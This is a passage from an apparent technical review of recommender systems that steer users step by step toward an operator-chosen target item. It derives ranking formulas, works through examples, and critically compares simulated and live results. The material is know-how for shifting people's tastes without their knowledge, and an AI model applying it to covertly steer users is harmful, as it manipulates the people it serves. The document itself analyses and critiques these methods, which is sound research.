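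Bi and colleagues make the same objection and add two others. First, the special mask is part of the network, so a company can't easily add it to the recommender it already runs. Second, the network has no explicit objective of steering the user, which they suggest is why it raised interest so little in their own simulation.

### Imitation and accidental sequences

Hou and colleagues object that a system which imitates histories will have trouble finding better paths than those in the data. A Transformer can still combine parts of different histories into a path that no single user followed, just as Eric's path joins part of Tom's to part of Jenny's. But the loss doesn't reward better paths. If someone watched 40 unrelated films before happening to end at *The Notebook*, the network has to reproduce those films as faithfully as the ones that made a difference.

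A more basic problem is that one item can follow another for reasons unrelated to influence. Tom may have watched *Avatar* after *The Terminator* because it was on television that evening. Such accidents especially affect the graph, where a link from one user's odd sequence counts as much as a link from a sequence shared by hundreds. Isolated accidents matter less in the network because it learns from many histories at once, but it can't average out a cause that affects everyone, such as the order in which a website lists its films.

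MovieLens has this problem because its users rate films they have already seen, often years earlier. *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens* (Fan, Ji and colleagues, 2023) examines how the site collects these ratings. New users first have to rate 15 films from a limited selection. The site then recommends more films to rate, based on their ratings so far. In data from 2015 to 2018, 49 percent of users entered all their ratings within a single day, which is too short a time to have watched all the films, so the order of the ratings can't be the order of viewing. MovieLens-1M comes from an older version of the site, so the exact figures may differ, but that version also used a recommender to suggest films to rate.

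*Does It Look Sequential?* (Klenitskiy, Volodkevich and colleagues, 2024) tested how much next-item models depend on the order of users' histories by training them on 15 data sets and then shuffling the histories in the test data. On MovieLens-20M, a larger collection from the same site, shuffling cut the share of correct top-10 predictions by about 60 percent, one of the largest drops in the study. The order therefore contains a lot of information. This does not contradict what Fan and colleagues found, because a site that chooses the next films to rate from the previous ratings will produce a very predictable order. Fan and colleagues consider this the main reason why models that use order do well on MovieLens.

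The Lastfm data have a similar weakness. According to the documentation, GroupLens' *hetrec2011-lastfm-2k* (2011), the timestamps record when users attached tags such as "metal" to artists. The data include how often people listened to each artist, but not when, so a "path" from one artist to the next may only show a user organizing a music collection. The documentation's only example of a timestamp is midnight on 1 April 2009, Spanish time. If that is typical, the data give only the date, and the order of artists tagged on the same day is arbitrary.

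The one complete path that Zhu and colleagues print could be a case of this. It leads a user from the action film *Bulletproof* to the Italian comedy *Mille bolle blu*. First come six action films, including *Anaconda* and *Broken Arrow*, then *Space Jam*, which is both an adventure and a comedy, and then three more comedies. The genre changes smoothly, as the researchers say, but the release dates are also very close. *Bulletproof* came out in 1996, as did eight of the ten films between it and the target, and the other two came out in 1997. A gradual change of taste would not explain these dates, but people rating a batch of recent releases together would.

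Researchers can't use the usual scores to distinguish between these explanations, because the simulator learned from the same histories as the network. If people tend to rate *First Kid* after *Space Jam* because the site lists them together, the network will recommend them in that order and the simulator will predict that the user accepts. To find out whether *Space Jam* makes anyone more interested in *First Kid*, researchers would have to show *Space Jam* to some randomly chosen users and not to others, then compare the two groups.

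## Scoring each next item by how far it moves the user

Bi and colleagues' method, Iterative Preference Guidance, calculates how far accepting each item in the catalogue would move a particular user toward the target. It weighs that distance against the chance that the user accepts the item. The coordinates for this calculation come from an ordinary next-item model trained on other people's histories, but the method doesn't copy the routes those people took. The system recommends one item per round, as a short-video feed does, and recalculates whenever the user accepts something.

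### Deriving the score

At the start of each round, the next-item model turns the user's history into a user vector. The exact way to find out what a candidate would do is to add it to the history, run the model again and see whether the new user vector matches the target better. In the catalogue of 3,533 items that Bi and colleagues used, that means 3,533 runs per user per round. They avoid this by assuming that the model's user vector follows the drift equation, so that an accepted item pulls it a fixed fraction of the way toward itself. The guiding value is the resulting change in the user's match with the target:

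guiding value = (new user vector − old user vector) · target vector

According to the drift equation, the new vector is γ × old user vector + (1 − γ) × item vector. Subtracting the old vector leaves (1 − γ) × (item vector − old user vector), so:

guiding value = (1 − γ) × (item vector − user vector) · target vector

The factor (1 − γ) is the same for every candidate, and dropping it doesn't change their order. The system therefore ranks items by:

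score = acceptance probability × (item vector − user vector) · target vector

The second part is the item's match with the target minus the user's current match with the target. An item helps only if it is closer to the target than the user is, so a film that was useful in the first round may be useless by the tenth. Since γ has dropped out, the operator doesn't need to know how quickly the user's tastes change. The ranking only requires that tastes move in a straight line toward whatever the user accepts.

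Ranking items by guiding value alone would always put the target first. Multiplying guiding value by the acceptance probability gives the target a score of zero for a user who has no chance of accepting it.

The formula also casts doubt on Bi and colleagues' explanation for the weaker result of their weighted sum, which was that it rewarded similarity to the target instead of change in the user. For a given user, the change is the similarity minus a constant. Subtracting a constant from every item's total doesn't change their order, so the sum would have picked the same items with either term. Its weaker result must come from adding instead of multiplying, or from the weight the researchers chose.

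Multiplication only works if the acceptance probability can't be negative. Bi and colleagues mention the inner product as one way to calculate it, but an inner product can be negative. An item that the user dislikes and that leads away from the target would then get a positive score, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. Applying a sigmoid function to the inner product prevents this.

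### A worked example

Suppose a user is at (1, 0) and the target is at (0, 1). A bridging item at (0.71, 0.71) lies halfway between them. The acceptance probability is the inner product, γ is 0.8, and the user accepts every recommendation. At the start, the bridging item has an acceptance probability of 0.71 and a guiding value of 0.71, so its score, the product of the two, is about 0.50. The target has a guiding value of 1 but an acceptance probability of 0, so its score is 0.

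| Bridging items accepted | User vector | Acceptance of target | Score of target | Acceptance of bridging item | Score of bridging item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.71 | **0.504** |
| 1 | (0.94, 0.14) | 0.14 | 0.122 | 0.77 | **0.437** |
| 2 | (0.90, 0.26) | 0.26 | 0.190 | 0.82 | **0.371** |
| 3 | (0.86, 0.35) | 0.35 | 0.226 | 0.86 | **0.311** |
| 4 | (0.83, 0.42) | 0.42 | 0.243 | 0.89 | **0.258** |
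| 5 | (0.81, 0.48) | 0.48 | **0.249** | 0.91 | 0.212 |

The user becomes more and more likely to accept bridging items, but each one moves the user less. After five bridging items, the target has the higher score, so the system shows it, with a predicted acceptance probability of 0.48.

If the system had shown the target first, the user would have refused it. A refusal doesn't move the user, so they would have refused every later showing too. But if the user accepted every recommendation, showing the target five times would raise the match to 0.67, compared with 0.48 for the bridging items.

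By the table's probabilities, though, the chance that a user accepts all five bridging items in a row is only about 34 percent. If refusals did no harm and the system tried again after each one, it would need about six rounds on average to collect five acceptances.

It may be better to hold the target back even when the user has an even chance of accepting it. More bridging items could have raised that chance to nearly 0.71. Whether to wait depends on how many rounds are left and how much harm a refusal would do, but the score doesn't include either factor.

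### Adding it to an existing recommender

The calculation uses only the user vector, the item vectors and the acceptance probabilities, all of which many recommenders already produce. The operator re-sorts the trained model's output without changing the model or learning new parameters. To change the target, the operator swaps in a different item vector.

As Bi and colleagues describe it, the method updates the user vector only when the user accepts an item. Like Zhu and colleagues' network, it therefore learns nothing from a refusal, and without an extra rule it ranks the refused item first again in the next round.

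### The simulated test

Bi and colleagues tested the method on artificial users. Each user and item had 20 coordinates, two for each of ten categories. To create training data, they ran 100 rounds in which 30 percent of recommendations drew on the users' true tastes and 70 percent were random. This produced logs for 6,034 users and 3,533 items, with an average of 26.9 accepted items per user. They trained SASRec, a widely used Transformer-based next-item model, on these logs. In the test, each method had 20 rounds to move users toward each of 50 randomly chosen targets. The hit ratio is the share of recommendations that users accepted, and the interest gains are changes in the inner product.

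| Method | Hit ratio | Gain after 5 rounds | After 10 | After 15 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items | 0.106 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| Ordinary recommender (SASRec) | 0.556 | −0.006 | −0.008 | −0.006 | −0.003 |
| Influential Recommender Network | 0.503 | 0.017 | 0.035 | 0.051 | 0.065 |
| SASRec with weighted sum | 0.377 | 0.052 | 0.116 | 0.168 | 0.208 |
| SASRec with Iterative Preference Guidance | 0.402 | 0.086 | 0.171 | 0.227 | 0.265 |

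The interest gain was about four times that of the network. With steering, the average user accepted about 8 of the 20 recommendations, compared with 11 from the ordinary recommender.

Interest rose by 0.086 in the first five rounds but by only 0.038 in the last five, when the weighted sum did slightly better (0.040). Some slowing is expected because the guiding value shrinks as the user approaches the target. Bi and colleagues also plotted the path of a single user. This user's tastes moved steadily toward the target, through items that combined features of the user's tastes and the target, but they hardly moved with the other two steering methods.

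The simulator moves users by the same drift equation from which Bi and colleagues derived the guiding value. The task was still not trivial, because the method used coordinates that SASRec had learned from the logs instead of the users' true ones, and the simulated users could get bored, which the formula leaves out. But the test doesn't measure how well the method works if the equation is wrong. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, for instance, a film that someone dislikes pushes them away from it, and the guiding value could count that film as progress toward the target. The comparison with the network is also somewhat unfair, since the network worked from the logs without any built-in rule about how users move.

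### Groups of items and personal drift rates

*ITMPRec* (2025), by Lian, Song and Ge, extended this approach, and Hou and colleagues describe and test ITMPRec alongside the original. ITMPRec first uses k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the item vectors into groups of similar items, and treats the centre of each group as an intention. If someone has just watched three heist films, the intention might be "heist films", and ITMPRec scores candidates partly at this broader level. Hou and colleagues used 256 groups for a catalogue of 3,040 films, or about a dozen films per group. The system then reorders only an ordinary recommender's ten best candidates, which keeps its recommendations close to what the user already likes.

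ITMPRec also gives each user a personal drift rate in place of a common γ, which allows for some people's tastes changing faster than others'. In the basic formula, this rate multiplies the score of every candidate for a given user equally, so it can't change which one comes first. It can affect the ranking only if the score has another part that it doesn't multiply, such as one for intentions. A later news recommender, Li, Cui and Hu's *ONeRec* (2026), also has a personal coefficient for openness, and it updates a user's interests at a rate that changes over time.

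Hou and colleagues ran both methods on films, Steam video games and Amazon books, with paths of ten items. Interest gain in this table is the change in log probability.

| Data and method | Mean acceptance | Interest gain | Rank gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films, Influential Recommender Network | 0.84 | 1.73 | 443 |
| Films, Iterative Preference Guidance | 0.45 | 2.25 | 169 |
| Films, ITMPRec | 0.45 | 2.27 | 164 |
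| Games, Influential Recommender Network | 0.35 | −0.05 | 30 |
| Games, Iterative Preference Guidance | 0.24 | 0.18 | 36 |
| Games, ITMPRec | 0.24 | 0.18 | 35 |
| Books, Influential Recommender Network | 0.50 | 0.31 | 171 |
| Books, Iterative Preference Guidance | 0.50 | 1.11 | 470 |
| Books, ITMPRec | 0.50 | 1.10 | 473 |

The intentions and personal rates made almost no difference. When Hou and colleagues scored the same paths with a different simulator, ITMPRec was slightly ahead on acceptance, interest gain and rank gain for all three data sets. However, the comparison leaves out ITMPRec's target selection, in which Lian and colleagues favour targets that the user already has a fair chance of accepting. Hou and colleagues drew the targets for this test at random.

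Iterative Preference Guidance also looks worse in the table than in the original simulation. It still beat the network on interest gain everywhere, but on films the network raised the target by far more places and kept acceptance nearly twice as high. On games, its mean acceptance was 0.24, which is poor for a method that multiplies by acceptance to avoid unlikely items. One possible reason is that the method took its coordinates from one next-item model, BERT4Rec, while the results were evaluated with another, SASRec. With the second simulator, its interest gain on games was −0.11, so by that measure the steering made users slightly less interested in the target.

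### When the best next step is a dead end

Like greedy re-sorting, Iterative Preference Guidance and ITMPRec choose one step at a time, so they never pick an item whose only benefit is making a later item acceptable to the user.

Suppose a film's three coordinates stand for science fiction, romance and period drama. A viewer at (1, 0, 0) likes only science fiction, and the target is a present-day romance at (0, 1, 0). The viewer accepts any film with a match of at least 0.25 and, to keep the example short, moves halfway toward each accepted film. The catalogue also has space adventures with a small love story at (0.98, 0.2, 0), time-travel films set in the past at (0.6, 0, 0.8), and period romances at (0, 0.6, 0.8).

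In the first round, a space adventure scores 0.98 × 0.2, or about 0.20, and everything else scores zero. In the second round, another space adventure scores highest by a small margin. The viewer's romance coordinate is now 0.15, which gives the target the highest score, so the system shows it. The viewer refuses because a match of 0.15 is too low. Nothing has changed, so the system shows the target again and the viewer refuses again. A rule that removed refused films wouldn't help, because further space adventures can't raise the romance coordinate above 0.2. The time-travel films now have a negative guiding value because they contain less romance than the viewer's current taste, so the system never picks them.

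Yet recommending a time-travel film first would lead the viewer to the target. The viewer would accept it, with a match of 0.6, and move to (0.8, 0, 0.4). A period romance would then have a match of 0.32, and accepting it would move the viewer to (0.4, 0.3, 0.6). The target would then have a match of 0.30, and the viewer would accept it as the third film.

The strict cut-off makes this case harsher. If acceptance were random, a viewer with a 15 percent chance of accepting the target would take it after about seven attempts on average, so the greedy system would waste rounds but not get stuck forever.

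Hou and colleagues argue that greedy selection often produces poor paths. Their system, which optimises the whole path, had higher interest gains than either greedy method on all three data sets. This doesn't prove that greedy selection caused the difference, because their system also uses a different model and was trained with the simulator used to score the main results. Wang and colleagues (2025) also list long-term rewards among the field's remaining difficulties.

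Checking every possible path is impractical. With 3,533 items, there are about 12.5 million possible paths of two items and 44 billion of three, and the system would have to search them again for each user and each target.

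## Optimising the whole path with reinforcement learning

A program can't check billions of paths for every user, but it can try a few, score them, and learn to produce more like the best ones. Hou and colleagues train their system, ProRL, this way. The score covers the whole path, so an item can be credited for a benefit that appears two or three steps later.

### Training on complete paths

ProRL first learns to imitate histories, as Zhu and colleagues' network does, but from more selective examples. Hou and colleagues cut each history wherever two neighbouring items share no feature. For films, the features are genres, excluding drama because it is too broad. On MovieLens, the imitator's interest gain was −0.05 with randomly cut histories and 0.86 with histories cut by shared features, while mean acceptance fell from 0.91 to 0.87. Cutting histories this way removes abrupt jumps, but it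 would still keep two action films together if a website just happened to list them that way.

The network is a small Transformer with about two million parameters, not counting embeddings. It generates four short codes for each item instead of picking directly from the catalogue. GPT-4 writes a description of each item, an embedding model turns the description into numbers, and another network compresses those numbers into the codes. Similar items tend to share their first codes, so what the network learns about one film carries over to others like it. The network ends the path by generating a stop token, so it also learns how long the path should be, up to ten items.

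Reinforcement learning starts from this pretrained policy. For each history and target, the current policy generates 16 paths, drawing items at random according to their probabilities. The user simulator supplies the interest gain, rank gain and mean acceptance of each path, and training adjusts the network to increase this objective:

objective = average path reward − 0.01 × distance from the pretrained policy

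The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(current probability ÷ pretrained probability) over the paths that the current policy produces. Penalising it discourages the network from producing strange or repetitive paths that happen to score well. The penalty is mild, since even if every path the policy produced were 100 times as likely as under the pretrained network, the deduction would be only about 0.05.

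The standard way to improve such an objective is the policy gradient. Leaving out the penalty, it changes the network's parameters in this direction:

update = average over sampled paths of [path reward × sum over steps of ∇ log P(item | history, target, earlier items)]

The term ∇ log P is the direction of change in the parameters that most quickly makes the chosen item more likely. If one path to *The Notebook* scores 3 and another scores 1, the update raises the probability of the items on both paths, but three times as strongly for the first. Because probabilities must add up to 1, over many updates the better path becomes more likely and the worse one less likely.

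### Why the paths became too long

This standard method failed when Hou and colleagues tried it on films and books. They trained separate policies on interest gain, rank gain and mean acceptance, and repeated each experiment five times. Within a few hundred updates, the policies were producing maximum-length paths that were nearly identical for every user.

The cause is the step rewards, which add up to the score of the whole path. In these experiments the average step reward was positive for all three measures. If an average step earns 0.3 and a well-chosen one earns 0.6, ten average steps earn 3.0 and four well-chosen steps earn 2.4, so the program gets more reward for adding mediocre items than for finding good ones.

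(It is less obvious why this should happen with mean acceptance, since an average doesn't automatically grow with each item. After the first item, a step earns something only if it pulls the average up.)

The path that earns 3.0 is better by this measure. Hou and colleagues accept that the best possible paths may be long, but they object to the order in which the network learns. Early in training, the sampled paths differ in length much more often than in quality, so the network quickly learns to extend the path and settles on long paths before it has learned which items to choose.

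They also prove a theorem about a simplified policy that only chooses whether to stop or continue, with the same probability of stopping, p, at every step. If μ₁, μ₂ and so on are the average rewards of the steps for paths that reach them, then:

expected reward = μ₁ + μ₂(1 − p) + μ₃(1 − p)² + …

When every μ is positive, lowering p always increases the total. Informally, the theorem is that the probability of stopping shrinks toward zero roughly as fast as 1 divided by the training time, and the average path length approaches the maximum. In the proof, once p is at or below one half, each unit of training time adds at least a quarter of the smallest average step reward to 1/p. If that reward is 0.3 and p starts at 0.5, 1/p rises from 2 to at least 77 after 1,000 units. The probability of stopping is then at most 1.3 percent, and with a limit of ten items, the average path has grown from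 two items to more than nine.

The theorem assumes that average step rewards are fixed and does not account for which items are chosen, so it explains why paths grow longer but not why they all become alike.

### Two corrections to the update

The first correction, reward centring, subtracts the average step reward from the reward for each step. In the example, the ten average steps then total 0 and the four good ones total 4 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 1.2, so the shorter path scores higher. Adding an item to the path raises the total only if its reward is above the average of 0.3.

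Hou and colleagues measure the average step reward during the first round of training and then freeze it. They use one average for all positions, although the step rewards for rank gain decline slowly along the path. When later steps earn less than early ones, their centred rewards average below zero, which slightly favours stopping early. As the policy improves, however, a typical step earns more than the frozen average, so longer paths again bring a higher total reward. ProRL's paths on MovieLens grew from 1.6 items after the first round of training to 3.8 after the tenth, but stayed well below the limit.

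The amount to subtract from each step's reward is hard to set by hand. In a test on books, with interest gain as the only reward, paths grew to about ten items when the researchers subtracted little or nothing. Path length fluctuated at a deduction of 0.6, on a scale where 1 is the typical spread of step rewards. At 0.8, paths shrank to about one item. When the researchers subtracted the measured average instead, path length settled at three to four items.

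The second correction changes how each item is credited. The basic update multiplies every step by the reward of the whole path, even though the third item can't affect the rewards of the first two. For each step, ProRL counts only the rewards from that step onward, known as the reward-to-go. It then subtracts a baseline, the average reward-to-go at the same position across the paths sampled for the same user and target. The result is called the advantage, and the update raises the probability of items with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one.

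GRPO, a method that became popular for training language models, also compares several outputs for the same input. But in the version that Hou and colleagues describe, it compares only the totals, and every step of a path gets the same advantage. Suppose two sampled paths have these centred rewards:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A, reward | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
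| Path B, reward | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Path A, reward-to-go | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.2 | |
| Path B, reward-to-go | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | |
| Path A, advantage in ProRL | 0 | −0.8 | −0.35 | |
| Path B, advantage in ProRL | 0 | +0.8 | +0.35 | |

The totals are equal, so GRPO's advantage is zero for every item and the program learns nothing from these two paths. ProRL learns to favour path B's second and third items. Its comparison of the second items is imperfect because they followed different first items. Path A's first item may already have brought most of the available gain, leaving little for the second to add.

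Hou and colleagues tested this correction by training on MovieLens with five versions of the update, all with the same centred rewards. REINFORCE is the basic version, and A2C uses a second network, called a critic, to estimate the baseline.

| Update | Mean acceptance | Interest gain | Rank gain | Path length after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0.58 | 1.63 | 330 | 1.5 |
| GRPO | 0.63 | 1.48 | 285 | 10.0 |
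| A2C | 0.86 | 1.70 | 528 | 5.3 |
| Reward-to-go, no baseline | 0.69 | 2.38 | 676 | 4.1 |
| ProRL | 0.85 | 2.85 | 728 | 3.8 |

Most of the improvement in interest gain over REINFORCE comes from ignoring past rewards, a textbook technique. The baseline for each position adds less to interest gain and more to acceptance. In the table, GRPO had centred rewards and still made every path ten items long, so centring alone doesn't fix the length problem. Hou and colleagues link the unstable lengths to noise in the updates. In the first round, the variance of ProRL's advantages was 6 percent of REINFORCE's, compared with 22 percent for GRPO. Noise can't be the whole explanation, though, because REINFORCE was the noisiest and its paths became too short.

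### Results on films, games and books

The three data sets are MovieLens-1M, video games from the online shop Steam, and books from Amazon. In the raw data, the average Steam user has three recorded interactions and the average Amazon user has fewer. Hou and colleagues kept only Steam users with at least 20 interactions and Amazon users with at least 100, so the results are about unusually active customers. They held back a tenth of the users for the test, which covered 6,000 to 10,000 pairs of histories and targets per data set.

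ProRL achieved a higher interest gain than all the earlier steering methods. The table compares it with the methods whose results have not yet been given here. FEARec is an ordinary recommender with greedy re-sorting. The path planner and the agent are Wang and colleagues' language-model systems, and the agent's training also uses a critic. Coherence again measures how many neighbouring items share a feature.

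| Data and method | Mean acceptance | Coherence | Interest gain | Rank gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, FEARec with re-sorting | 0.52 | 0.40 | 1.88 | 140 |
| Films, language-model planner | 0.61 | 0.63 | 2.47 | 663 |
| Films, language-model agent | 0.49 | 0.34 | 2.49 | 355 |
| Films, ProRL | 0.85 | 0.84 | 2.85 | 728 |
| Games, FEARec with re-sorting | 0.43 | 0.72 | −0.02 | 23 |
| Games, language-model planner | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 11 |
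| Games, language-model agent | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 62 |
| Games, ProRL | 0.56 | 0.87 | 1.12 | 340 |
| Books, FEARec with re-sorting | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 211 |
| Books, language-model planner | 0.57 | 0.51 | 1.67 | 429 |
| Books, language-model agent | 0.55 | 0.44 | 1.73 | 477 |
| Books, ProRL | 0.86 | 0.68 | 2.98 | 1,383 |

ProRL's advantage is modest on films and large elsewhere. For films, the probability of the target typically grew by a factor of 17 with ProRL and 12 with the agent. For books, the factors were 20 and 6. ProRL trained on the simulator that produced these scores, but it also had the highest interest gain under three other simulators. Both language-model systems ran on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, so the table is weak evidence of what current language models could do.

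Hou and colleagues see the high coherence as evidence that the paths are genuinely good, because coherence isn't part of the reward. But they selected the pretraining examples by almost the same rule that defines coherence, and the pretrained model already had a coherence of 0.75 on films, 0.95 on games and 0.69 on books. Reinforcement learning raised coherence on films, lowered it on games and hardly changed it on books.

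On MovieLens, reinforcement learning raised the interest gain from 0.86 to 2.85 and the rank gain from 254 to 728 places, while mean acceptance fell from 0.867 to 0.854. Mean acceptance fell further on Steam, from 0.745 to 0.563. If the Steam figures are real probabilities and each response is independent, the chance that a user accepts every item on a four-item path drops from about 31 to 10 percent. The interest gain doesn't reflect this drop because it assumes that the user accepts everything.

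Removing centring raised mean acceptance to 0.97 on films and 0.94 on games, but reduced interest gain to 1.24 and 0.32. The gain on games was lower than before reinforcement learning began. Hou and colleagues explain that acceptance brings frequent positive rewards, so it dominates training unless centring removes its average.

Removing the acceptance term from the reward lowered acceptance less than one might expect, to 0.77 on films, 0.51 on games and 0.81 on books. Much of ProRL's acceptance therefore seems to come from elsewhere, probably from pretraining on histories and the penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. Interest gain also fell without the acceptance term, from 2.85 to 2.13 on films, so the two aims didn't always conflict. On books, rank gain was the essential part of the reward. Without it, interest gain fell from 2.98 to 1.15 and the target climbed 126 places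 instead of 1,383.

### The pretrained model already produced good paths

Hou and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning had taught the network anything new. They sampled several paths from the pretrained model for each user and target, and recorded the highest interest gain in each group.

| Data | One path | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | ProRL after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
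| Films | 1.13 | 2.78 | 3.36 | 2.85 |
| Games | 0.24 | 1.87 | 2.48 | 1.12 |
| Books | 0.15 | 2.25 | 3.08 | 2.98 |

The best of ten paths had a higher interest gain than ProRL on all three data sets, and on the games data set even the best of five did. The pretrained model could already produce effective paths, but it gave them low probability, and reinforcement learning made them more likely. Another experiment fits this explanation. When Hou and colleagues started reinforcement learning after only 1 percent of the pretraining, the network failed to learn a useful policy, presumably because it almost never generated a good path to reinforce.

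These results suggest that an operator could skip reinforcement learning, sample ten paths from the pretrained model, and use the one with the highest score. That would require running the simulator for every user, whereas ProRL needs it only during training. The best-of-ten figures also somewhat overstate the pretrained model's performance, because they are based on the path with the highest interest gain, whether or not the user would accept the items on it. Choosing the highest of several imperfect estimates also tends to yield one that is too high. A fair test would choose among the ten paths by the full reward and then score the chosen path with a different simulator.

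The finding also weakens Hou and colleagues' objection that a system which imitates histories will have trouble finding good new paths.

### A system that sets its own targets

The operator gives ProRL its target, but the system that Xia and colleagues built to get more attention for little-known items generates its own targets, so it has to learn which targets to choose as well as how to steer users toward them.

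The component that sets targets uses a user's latest interactions to calculate the centre and spread of a bell-shaped distribution in the embedding space. It then draws a target at random from this distribution, which lets it try out different directions. The target need not match any real item. To keep targets out of empty regions, Xia and colleagues give both components a reward of zero if the target is farther from the centre of the catalogue than the most distant real item.

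The target-setting component earns user feedback plus a weighted bonus for obscurity:

obscurity bonus = −log(share of users who responded positively to the item)

A video that half of all users liked earns a bonus of 0.7, and one that 1 percent liked earns 4.6. The second component picks the recommendations only from the real items closest to the target.

The bonus depends on how many people liked an item, regardless of how many had the chance to see it. A good video that the platform never showed can therefore earn the same bonus as a bad one that nobody enjoyed, and only the feedback part of the reward distinguishes them.

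Xia and colleagues tested the system on simulated users based on KuaiRec and KuaiRand, two sets of logs from the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou. Sessions were capped at 30 or 50 videos and ended early if a user was shown three videos in a row from the most popular fifth of the catalogue. For each setting, the table compares the new system with whichever of seven other reinforcement learning methods collected the most feedback reward. The Gini index measures inequality of exposure, from 0 percent if every item gets equal exposure to nearly 100 percent if one item gets it all.

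| Data and session limit | Method | Total feedback reward | Videos watched | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KuaiRec, 30 | Xia and colleagues | 30.0 | 27.8 | 98.2% |
| KuaiRec, 30 | DNAIR | 17.4 | 21.0 | 99.2% |
| KuaiRec, 50 | Xia and colleagues | 43.4 | 40.3 | 97.2% |
| KuaiRec, 50 | DNAIR | 21.9 | 26.8 | 98.9% |
| KuaiRand, 30 | Xia and colleagues | 10.0 | 27.9 | 95.5% |
| KuaiRand, 30 | SAC4IR | 6.2 | 23.6 | 99.7% |
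| KuaiRand, 50 | Xia and colleagues | 15.4 | 43.4 | 94.7% |
| KuaiRand, 50 | DNAIR | 8.0 | 30.5 | 98.2% |

The gain in fairness was small. Exposure remained extremely unequal, and on KuaiRand the system's Gini index varied by 5 to 7 points, more than its lead over the next best method.

The gain in user satisfaction depends heavily on the rule about leaving. On KuaiRand, SQN scored 0.42 per video and the new system 0.36, but SQN's simulated users left after about four videos, so its total was only 1.7. The rule penalises a system for showing popular videos even when users like them. Xia and colleagues chose it so the simulation would test fairness. The new system kept its lead with limits of two to six popular videos in a row, but that doesn't establish whether real people leave for this reason.

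The experiment does give some support to learned targets. When Xia and colleagues removed the target-setting component and left the other to work alone, both accuracy and fairness were worse than in any other version. Removing the limit on where targets could lie also worsened results, but by less. So a useful target has to be reachable through real items, as a randomly drawn film in the other experiments always is.

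Since the operator supplies a formula instead of a list of items, the same design would work with profit margin in place of obscurity. An outsider would have to examine the formula to find out where the system was steering people.

### What platforms have tested on real users

Hou and colleagues consider language-model planners too expensive for industrial use and present their small network as a practical alternative, but they tested it only on public data. Companies have described live systems that use some of the same techniques, but none of the systems below leads users along a planned path to an item chosen in advance. Other platforms may do this and have little reason to publish it.

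The most similar system chooses a series of advertisements for each customer of the Chinese shopping app Taobao. *Learning to Infer User Hidden States for Online Sequential Advertising* (2020) describes training it on simulated clicks and purchases and testing it in live experiments on the app's homepage. Given one advertisement that a customer clicked and one that a customer ignored, the simulator rated the clicked one as more likely to be clicked about 73 percent of the time. The figure for purchases was 77 percent. Guessing would achieve 50 percent, so the system learned from a fairly rough imitation of customers.

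*RecoMind* (2025) also uses a simulator and reinforcement learning to optimise whole sessions, but its reward is engagement until the user leaves, and it has no target item. If the reward were instead the gain in the user's interest in a target item, much the same training procedure would produce a steering recommender.

Kuaishou's researchers say openly that they want to change what people do on the platform. *LiveForesighter* (2025) names converting viewers into people who send paid gifts or buy products as a goal of the company's livestream recommender. *Moment&Cross* (2024) examines whether data from short videos can help get more users to watch livestreams, and finds the largest improvement among those who rarely watched them. In one example, the system recommended an outdoor fishing livestream to someone who had watched fishing videos. That recommendation is one step toward a kind of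 content the company wants to promote, but an ordinary prediction model chose it.

Platforms can also get people to try new things without giving the system a target. *SPARC* (Shi, 2025) reports live tests of a recommender that explores beyond users' established interests, on a platform with tens of millions of daily users. Viewing time rose by 0.9 percent, and a measure of new content reaching 500 views within a day rose by 22.7 percent. *NEXT* (2026) describes a model that reasons about which video could sensibly follow the last one. In tests lasting several weeks on a platform with about 100 million users, it increased watch time by 0.53 percent and the number of different videos people saw by 0.51 percent. These systems serve two of the purposes researchers give for steering: promoting new content and widening people's interests. Anyone proposing a steering recommender for either purpose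 should compare it with these systems.

Planned paths to a goal are more common in education and health care, two fields that *Trajectory-Based Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) singles out. A student who follows a series of lessons usually knows what they lead to and wants to get there, whereas Eric doesn't know that his recommendations lead to *The Notebook*.

The most common way to promote a chosen item is still to raise its ranking score. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, write that platforms routinely do this for influencer partnerships, sponsored videos and political messages. They studied a well-meant case on a large short-video platform. For a week, the platform boosted videos in which celebrities urged people to go to sleep. The boost ran between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group of users. Late-night use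 in that group rose by 14.75 percent compared with the control group, and overall use by 2.18 percent. Usage stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to what the recommender learned from the campaign. Beforehand, it had shown some users too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it. Their response to the sleep reminders revealed this interest, and the recommender then showed them more celebrity content. ProRL trains against a fixed simulator, but a live recommender keeps learning from users' reactions to the steering and may then move them in a direction the operator never intended.

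The experiment also suggests that interest gain can't distinguish changing a user's tastes from discovering tastes the user already had. According to Luo and colleagues, the users had liked celebrities all along, and only the recommender's estimate of their interests changed. Similarly, the simulator's probability for *The Notebook* would rise whether a path of science-fiction romances revealed that Eric already liked love stories or led him to like them.

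## Planning the path with language models

Most of the methods so far represent a film only by who watched it, what those people watched next, and perhaps a few genre labels. If nobody in the data moved from science fiction toward *The Notebook*, there is little data for building a path between them. A large language model is trained on plot summaries, reviews and encyclopedia articles, so it can connect two films through a director, a theme or a historical period even if no recorded user watched both. In principle it could also plan a path to something nobody has tried yet, such as an album in the streaming service's new jazz catalogue, because a written description is enough. The recommendation experiments below don't test this, since their targets come from existing public data sets.

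### One prompt for the whole path

Wang and colleagues' first planner, LLM-IPP, is a prompt for an existing language model and needs no training. The prompt contains the user's gender, age and occupation, the titles and genres of the films in the user's history, and the target. The model must analyse the user's interests and then list at least five films between the last one watched and the target. Neighbouring films must be strongly related, for example by a shared genre or theme. No film may already be in the user's history, and all must date from before 2001, like the films in the data set.

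The minimum length stops the model from recommending the target immediately. The prompt has no explicit instruction to choose films the user would accept, so acceptance depends on how the model applies the instruction to analyse the user's interests.

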